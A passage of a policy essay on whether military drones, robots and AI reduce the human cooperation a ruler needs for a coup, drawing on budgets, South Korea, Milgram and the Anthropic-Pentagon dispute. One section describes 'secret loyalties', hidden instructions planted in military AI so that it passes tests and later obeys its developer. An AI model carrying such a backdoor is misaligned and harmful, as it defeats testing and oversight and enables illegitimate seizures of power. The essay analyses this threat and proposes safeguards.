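Officials have not suggested paying for drones by cutting troops either. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, he expected to make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons", meaning the most advanced and expensive kind (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Moving money from fighter jets or missiles to drones does not reduce the number of soldiers. The Senate's draft bill also provides $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits, about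 33 times the amount for drones and drone defences.

### From a request to a working unit

A comparison of purchases and troops in the same year is unfair to the idea that machines replace soldiers, because the machines arrive much later. Money has to pass through several stages before it could affect a single post:

- *Approval.* The administration sent its 2027 request to Congress in April 2026. Senate appropriators published their bill in November, when the fiscal year was already seven weeks old. In the meantime the government usually runs on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding, and in 2025 the military spent an entire fiscal year that way for the first time.
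- *Contracts.* Congress passed about $152 billion of extra defence money through reconciliation in July 2025. Almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.
- *Delivery.* Replicator missed its target after two years. Ukraine has far more reason to hurry, and by mid-May 2026 its units had received only about 1,000 of the ground robots they had ordered through its online marketplace.
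- *Training.* A Ukrainian FPV pilot needs about five months before flying most missions alone.
- *Reorganisation.* Commanders have to decide that a unit with machines can manage with fewer people, and Congress then has to lower the ceiling.

If Congress approves the 2027 money early in 2027, the Pentagon signs most of the contracts within 18 months, and delivery and training take another year, units would be using the machines by the second half of 2029. The fiscal 2031 troop ceiling would be the first to reflect their experience. This timeline is a guess, and a war would shorten it, but it means that the troop numbers for 2026 and 2027 could not yet show an effect of DAWG's budget. Replicator is old enough to have had an effect, but a few hundred drones would not change the size of a force of 1.3 million.

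Because of these delays, the United States would have to start paying for the machines about now if it meant to replace large numbers of soldiers around 2030. Large-scale replacement therefore all but requires a rise in spending, but a rise is far from enough to ensure it, and most of the $54.6 billion may never arrive.

Even if the money arrived, it would be a poor guide to annual spending. Hegseth called the reconciliation funding a one-time investment, and the Department of War describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year" investment. Spread over four years, it would come to $13.4 billion a year, the same amount the Pentagon requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems in 2026. The Senate appropriators object to funding recurring purchases this way because manufacturers won't build factories when future orders are uncertain.

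Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems" this year. One-way drones are ammunition, so buying many of them doesn't mean an army plans to cut troops. It doesn't need many more troops to launch them either. The four-person crew near Kupiansk launched at least seven drones in a day, or about 2,500 a year at that pace. At that rate, 120 crews could use up 300,000 drones in a year. That is 480 people, or perhaps 1,500 with everyone who supports them. Purchases of reusable machines such as supply robots would be better evidence of whether an army needs fewer soldiers, because these machines do a daily job that somebody would otherwise have to do.

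When Replicator was new, Congress's researchers asked how many people the military would need to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, and how many that would leave for other work. They still listed both questions as open in January 2026. A budget that gave the planned crew for each type of machine would be a much better predictor of how many people the military will need than one that gives only the price.

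### South Korea's missing soldiers

South Korea's armed forces had about 690,000 members in the early 2000s. By July 2025 they had 450,000, according to defence ministry figures that Reuters reported the following month. Nearly half of the decline came after 2019, when the total was about 563,000. Since 2006 the military has disbanded or merged 17 of its 59 units of division size or larger.

The first part of this decline was deliberate. In 2005 the government adopted a plan to reduce the force to about 500,000 by 2020 and make up for the lost soldiers with better equipment. The later part was mostly demographic. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30 percent between 2019 and 2025, to about 230,000, because of the number of births around 2005, which buying robots could not change.

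The government also made its own shortage worse. The number of conscripts in uniform at any time is roughly the number who enlist each year multiplied by the years each one serves:

conscripts = yearly intake × length of service

South Korea cut army service from 21 months to 18 between 2018 and 2021. With an annual intake of 200,000, that reduces the number of conscripts serving at any one time from 350,000 to 300,000. The cut therefore removed one conscript in seven, on top of those lost to low birth rates. It was a popular political decision, and a future government could reverse it but would lose votes at the next election.

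The ministry could argue that tanks, missiles and sensors made up for some of the 190,000 soldiers whose posts it planned to abolish, but that would be hard to test because the force has not fought a war at either size. Machines do not appear to have replaced the next 50,000, whose posts went unfilled. The ministry said in 2025 that it was about 50,000 people short of what it needed to stay ready, which it would presumably not have said if machines had been doing their jobs. The birth figures leave little doubt that the shortage is real, although the ministry does have a reason to emphasise it, since it wants money and recruits.

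About 21,000 of the missing people were non-commissioned officers, the experienced professionals who train conscripts and maintain equipment. South Korea's military filled roughly 90 percent of its openings for career personnel in 2019 but only about half in 2024. This shortage is a serious obstacle to replacing conscripts with machines, because a robot that does the work of several riflemen can still need one skilled person to repair it. Conscripts are a poor substitute for these specialists because they leave after 18 months, so one who needs half a year to learn the work has only a year left to do it.

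### Crewed and uncrewed units on paper

The South Korean army's main response is Army TIGER, a programme to combine soldiers with drones, ground robots and networked armoured vehicles. The army set up a trial brigade in the 25th Division in 2022 and intends to convert its other combat brigades by 2040. In 2023, the defence ministry adopted a broader plan for crewed and uncrewed forces that also covers the navy and air force.

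Much less has reached ordinary units. The army tried out two uncrewed supply vehicles from Hyundai Rotem in 2021 and then wanted to buy a larger batch, but in 2025 a dispute between Hyundai Rotem and its rival Hanwha Aerospace over how to test the competing designs held up the purchase. Four years after the successful trial, most soldiers still had no such vehicle. The 22nd Division uses AI image analysis on its stretch of the border fence, but the system helps guards watch and does not patrol for them.

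The ministry's plan to cut border guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 is unusual because it specifies a job, a number of people and a date. The cut of 16,000 guards equals a third of the shortage the ministry reported in 2025, but only 7 percent of the fall in the country's troop numbers since the early 2000s.

In September 2025 the ministry also announced that it would train 500,000 "drone warriors" and teach conscripts to use a drone as readily as a rifle. That was more people than the armed forces had at the time, but a conscript army can train that many over several years as new recruits replace those who leave. If the plan works, South Korea will have many more drones but the same number of troops.

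Shrinking an army does not necessarily make it a weaker or stronger check on a ruler. South Korea's president used only about 1,500 troops across all sites on the night he declared martial law in December 2024, and he could have found that many in an army half the size. The decline in troop numbers has changed the argument for buying robots. A government can now want them because it cannot find enough soldiers, even if it trusts the soldiers it has, but it will end up with the same robots as a government that wants them out of distrust.

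### Britain's 20-40-40

Britain is a useful comparison for both countries because it has published a target for how much of its army's equipment should be crewed. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the British Army: 20 percent crewed vehicles such as tanks, 40 percent reusable uncrewed systems such as drones, and 40 percent single-use weapons, including shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones.

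A good part of the last 40 percent is equipment that armies have used for centuries, such as artillery shells, so these proportions do not amount to a plan for an army that is 80 percent uncrewed. They also apply only to equipment and do not show how many people operate each item. The review called for at least 100,000 soldiers, including 73,000 full-time ones and the reserves, with no cut to the size of the army, and favoured a small increase in the full-time number when there was money for it.

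## Who can still refuse when machines do the work

Britain's equipment target does not determine how many people the new machines will need. Who those people are also matters to the argument from dependence. An army that replaces its foot soldiers still has commanders who give the orders, operators who fly the drones, and repairers, programmers and suppliers who keep everything working, and any of them can refuse.

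### Two operators out of four

In the invented supply corps described earlier, the ruler needed 40 willing carriers out of 100 to move 40 loads in one night. Once each operator ran five robots, the ruler needed two willing operators out of four. The table shows how likely he is to find enough willing people in each case if everyone decides independently.

| Chance that each person is willing | At least 40 of 100 carriers | At least 2 of 4 operators |
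|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 69% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Reducing the number of people a ruler needs doesn't always reduce the restraint on him. If most of the corps objects, the robots help him a great deal. But if opinion is evenly divided, they make the outcome less certain, because three operators who refuse can stop him, while three carriers who refuse cannot.

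The main danger in a small force is that the ruler can choose everyone in it, and in practice would. Raising the average willingness of 100 carriers from 30 to 95 percent would take a purge, but with four operators it might take only a couple of transfers. The assumption that each person decides independently is also doubtful, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do.

### What each refusal would stop

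The estimates below are rough. They draw on the cases in Ukraine, Seoul and Beijing, and nobody has tested most of them.

| Who refuses | What stops | How soon | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Every unit that waits for their order | At once | Hours or days, if a deputy is willing |
| Operators | The machines they control | At once | Weeks for an FPV pilot's basic course, months before he can fly most missions alone, less if the drone flies itself |
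| Repairers | Machines that break | Days or weeks | Weeks to months |
| Programmers | Updates and fixes | Usually weeks | Months |
| Suppliers | A service, or deliveries of parts | Minutes for a service, months for parts | Months to years |

A commander's refusal can stop more than anyone else's, but only until his superiors bypass him, as they did with General Xu. American presidents can also dismiss generals. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), some lawmakers regard recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated. A new general normally has to win over the troops, but he doesn't need their support to use drones, because anyone with the access codes can operate them.

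Operators can also leave. In 2015 the US Air Force planned to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because it was losing crews faster than it could train them, The New York Times reported in *As Stress Drives Off Drone Operators, Air Force Must Cut Flights*. The cut was less than a tenth of the patrols, and the Air Force could choose which ones to drop.

If repairers refused to work, it would matter little on the night of a coup but a great deal over the following months. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, told Georgia Tech that people who want to understand military AI should look at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. That makes sense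 for a unit cut off in a war, but it would also mean that a commander needs fewer outsiders to cooperate.

Machines that already work keep running when a programmer quits, but a programmer who stays can alter thousands of them with a single update, for example by adding a way to switch them off. That makes programmers valuable to both sides, and a plotter would probably rather recruit them than have them quit.

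### Starlink in 2022 and Anthropic in 2026

Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025) describes a supplier's fastest refusal in the Ukraine war. In late September 2022, according to its sources, Elon Musk told SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was attacking. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian units lost contact with their drones, artillery crews had trouble aiming, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later took the town. Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

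If Reuters is right, Elon Musk alone stopped part of an offensive that thousands of soldiers were willing to carry out. Ukraine had no network comparable to Starlink to switch to. The episode is a poor model for restraining a tyrant, though, because Musk answered to nobody in Ukraine and could just as easily have cut off the defenders of an elected government.

Anthropic's refusal had much less immediate effect. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would accept no restrictions. The dispute became public in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*), and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. Yet the military used Claude with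 Maven to choose and rank targets in Iran, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. The government evidently could not remove the model immediately, and Anthropic did not switch it off.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. An analyst told RTÉ in March that the armed forces already used OpenAI's models and Grok, as well as cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement with the Pentagon included technical safeguards and human responsibility for the use of force. If those terms have real effect, Anthropic's stand may have helped OpenAI get some of what Anthropic had asked for. Otherwise, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a supplier that objected less.

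On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

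The government has a point, because an army can't plan a battle around software that its maker might disable, as Ukraine's experience at Beryslav shows. But a supplier can act as a check on the government only if it can withdraw, so the Pentagon would lose that check if it removed the risk.

### Milgram's four distances

Whether remote operators refuse orders as readily as soldiers on the spot is partly a question for psychology. Stanley Milgram of Yale University ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s and described them in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, increasing the voltage in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. Milgram varied the distance between the participant and the actor, with 40 participants at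 each distance.

| Where the victim was | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 |

A drone pilot falls somewhere in the middle, since he hears nothing but may see a man's face before he kills him.

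Participants were less obedient when the person giving the orders was farther away. When the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, only nine of 40 went to the end, and some participants lied to him about the shocks they were giving. Taking a pilot off the battlefield often moves him closer to his superiors, in a control room where they can watch his screen.

Two other versions of Milgram's experiment are relevant to repairers and small crews. When participants only helped with the test while somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Only four of 40 continued to 450 volts when two fellow "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, but an operator who works alone has no colleague to set that example.

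Critics have since weakened the case. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), the psychologist Gina Perry used Milgram's recordings to show that the experimenter often pressed people well beyond the script and that many participants suspected a trick. A 2020 reanalysis by Perry and colleagues found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. That could explain part of the effect of distance, because it is easier to doubt the suffering of a man in another room. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants went on because they believed in the research, not because they obeyed blindly. If so, a ruler would have to persuade his operators of his cause, and putting them behind a screen wouldn't persuade them.

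Studies of drone crews have measured distress rather than obedience. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared 709 US Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses after adjusting for factors such as age and experience. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators, of whom 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Killing by video evidently troubles some people, and pilots who fear losing their flying status have a reason to hide symptoms. But someone can be distressed by an order and still carry it out.

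Neither kind of evidence shows what operators would do in a coup. Milgram's participants faced no punishment for stopping, and nobody doubted that the experimenter was in charge. The Air Force crews were attacking foreigners under orders they had good reason to think lawful. In a coup, operators would have to decide which government was legitimate, knowing that the wrong choice could send them to prison.

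### Robots that answer to the president

Davidson and his co-authors worry more about having no human operators than about having obedient ones. Davidson told Filan that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted help with a coup would get little. Robots might not have that loyalty. Davidson thinks it could be completely legal today to program them to follow only the commander-in-chief.

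Forethought's paper explains how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is arming. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The paper also describes *secret loyalties*, hidden instructions that a developer puts into a system so that it passes every test and later obeys him.

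The argument holds only if machines can do the physical work of a coup, one person can control them, and the army stays out of the way. The first condition is not met today, because nobody has a machine that can arrest a minister. The second is closer to being met, because drones already do what their operators tell them, and all that remains is to reduce the number of operators.

On the third condition, Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of the machines, provided the other nine tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This also counts against some of the remedies, because a designer who wanted a safe robot might well program it to stop and wait when the law was unclear. Like hesitation among soldiers, that would help a parliament that only has to vote, but it would also help plotters who are already inside the palace.

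### Lindsay and the price of butter

Lindsay expects automation to make people more important. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgment, which means deciding what matters. Because the two are used together, AI that makes prediction easier also raises the demand for people who can decide what to do with the predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. War mostly involves bad data and hard choices, so they expect armies to need more skilled people at every level, down to corporals who can reprogram their equipment. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, adds that military institutions become more complex as a result.

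Much of what has happened since supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. An evacuation by robot in Ukraine required more than 50 people, and Maven has over 100,000 users. But the argument treats AI as a tool for prediction, and that view is now dated. AI systems can now write and debug much of the software that their corporal was supposed to fix.

The paper also describes an exception that could help coup plotters. Where people can specify their judgment in advance, there is an incentive to concentrate decisions at the top: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." Plotters can specify part of a coup this way, because they know the buildings, have a list of names, and can get addresses from phone data. They can't do the same for other parts, such as guessing whether a garrison will stay in its barracks, and Yoon's plan failed partly because he had not thought those parts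 through.

Lindsay and Davidson measure different things. An army can employ more people overall while a given order needs the consent of fewer, as in a headquarters where hundreds maintain the software and five approve the targets. Lindsay's experts would have more leverage than riflemen if they chose to use it, but he gives no reason to think they would.

### Software that refuses

A third group wants to build the refusal into the machine. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever directs them, and propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic already asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution is written for the company's general models, and some specialised ones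 may differ.

The proposal assumes that software can recognise an unlawful order in time. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law, while his soldiers had about two hours to judge it. A plotter could also give the software false information, as Yoon's side hid its purpose from its own troops. Simple rules might work better than legal reasoning. Colonel Kim needed only a rule about flights over the capital to delay the helicopters, and a drone could be programmed to follow the same rule.

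Someone also has to keep the system's refusals from being removed, because whoever controls the software can retrain it or install another model. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. Many weapons are too simple to refuse an order. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had nothing on board that could have evaluated one. For weapons like that, the system that authorises the launch would have to check whether the order is legal.

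A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That view is reasonable, since a robot that refused a lawful order could get soldiers killed. But it leaves refusal entirely to people, and other programmes are reducing the number of people involved.

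### Several suppliers and divided command

Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty planted in one company's systems would not reach the rest. The June memorandum also orders the Pentagon to bring in models from multiple vendors, though mainly to get the most advanced ones quickly.

Buying from several companies protects a government against a treacherous supplier, but it also gives a conscientious supplier less leverage to refuse. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had alternatives. Forethought hoped that contract terms would restrain governments because a government cannot change them alone. The Anthropic case suggests that a government can instead punish the company and sign with another. Refusal would work better if all suppliers insisted on the same terms, or if the law required them.

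The second recommendation is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, and judges might have a veto. But a coup may need only a small force. Yoon sent about 1,500 troops, fewer than an ordinary brigade commander has. A simple cap would not work, because an army could hardly function if nobody could direct a force of that size. A rule that applied only to armed machines in the capital, or only to orders against the country's own citizens, would interfere less with fighting a war.

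Passing orders through several officials is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Yoon's orders went through four military commands, whose commanders mostly passed them on.

The Pentagon is moving towards a more unified structure. Its leaders have set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate's draft defence bill provides for a similar command, whose duties would include training and doctrine. How much this concentrates control depends on whether the command's head could order machines into action or would only prepare them for other commanders.

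### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the current American rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which it does not define.

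Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the officials are the same both times, so four people are involved in all. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has gone through realistic testing and a legal review, and that trained operators can switch its functions off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or request operator input.

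Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, such as FPV drones with terminal guidance, don't need this approval. Nor do supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles and other objects, provided they don't target people. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed machines such as supply robots and surveillance drones. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

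The Pentagon may have rarely used the review. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days.

The directive was written to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines by what commanders and operators did not intend, and not with coups in mind. It calls for protection against tampering by "unauthorized parties", a term that does not cover a president or general who misuses his own forces. The four officials who approve weapons also owe their posts to the president.

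President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and the revision was reportedly still under way later that month. Congress may write its own version into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. The House draft asks for procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. Such records would have helped the South Korean prosecutors, who had to reconstruct orders from telephone calls that other officers overheard, but they would not have stopped Yoon from giving the orders, because he was the commander-in-chief.
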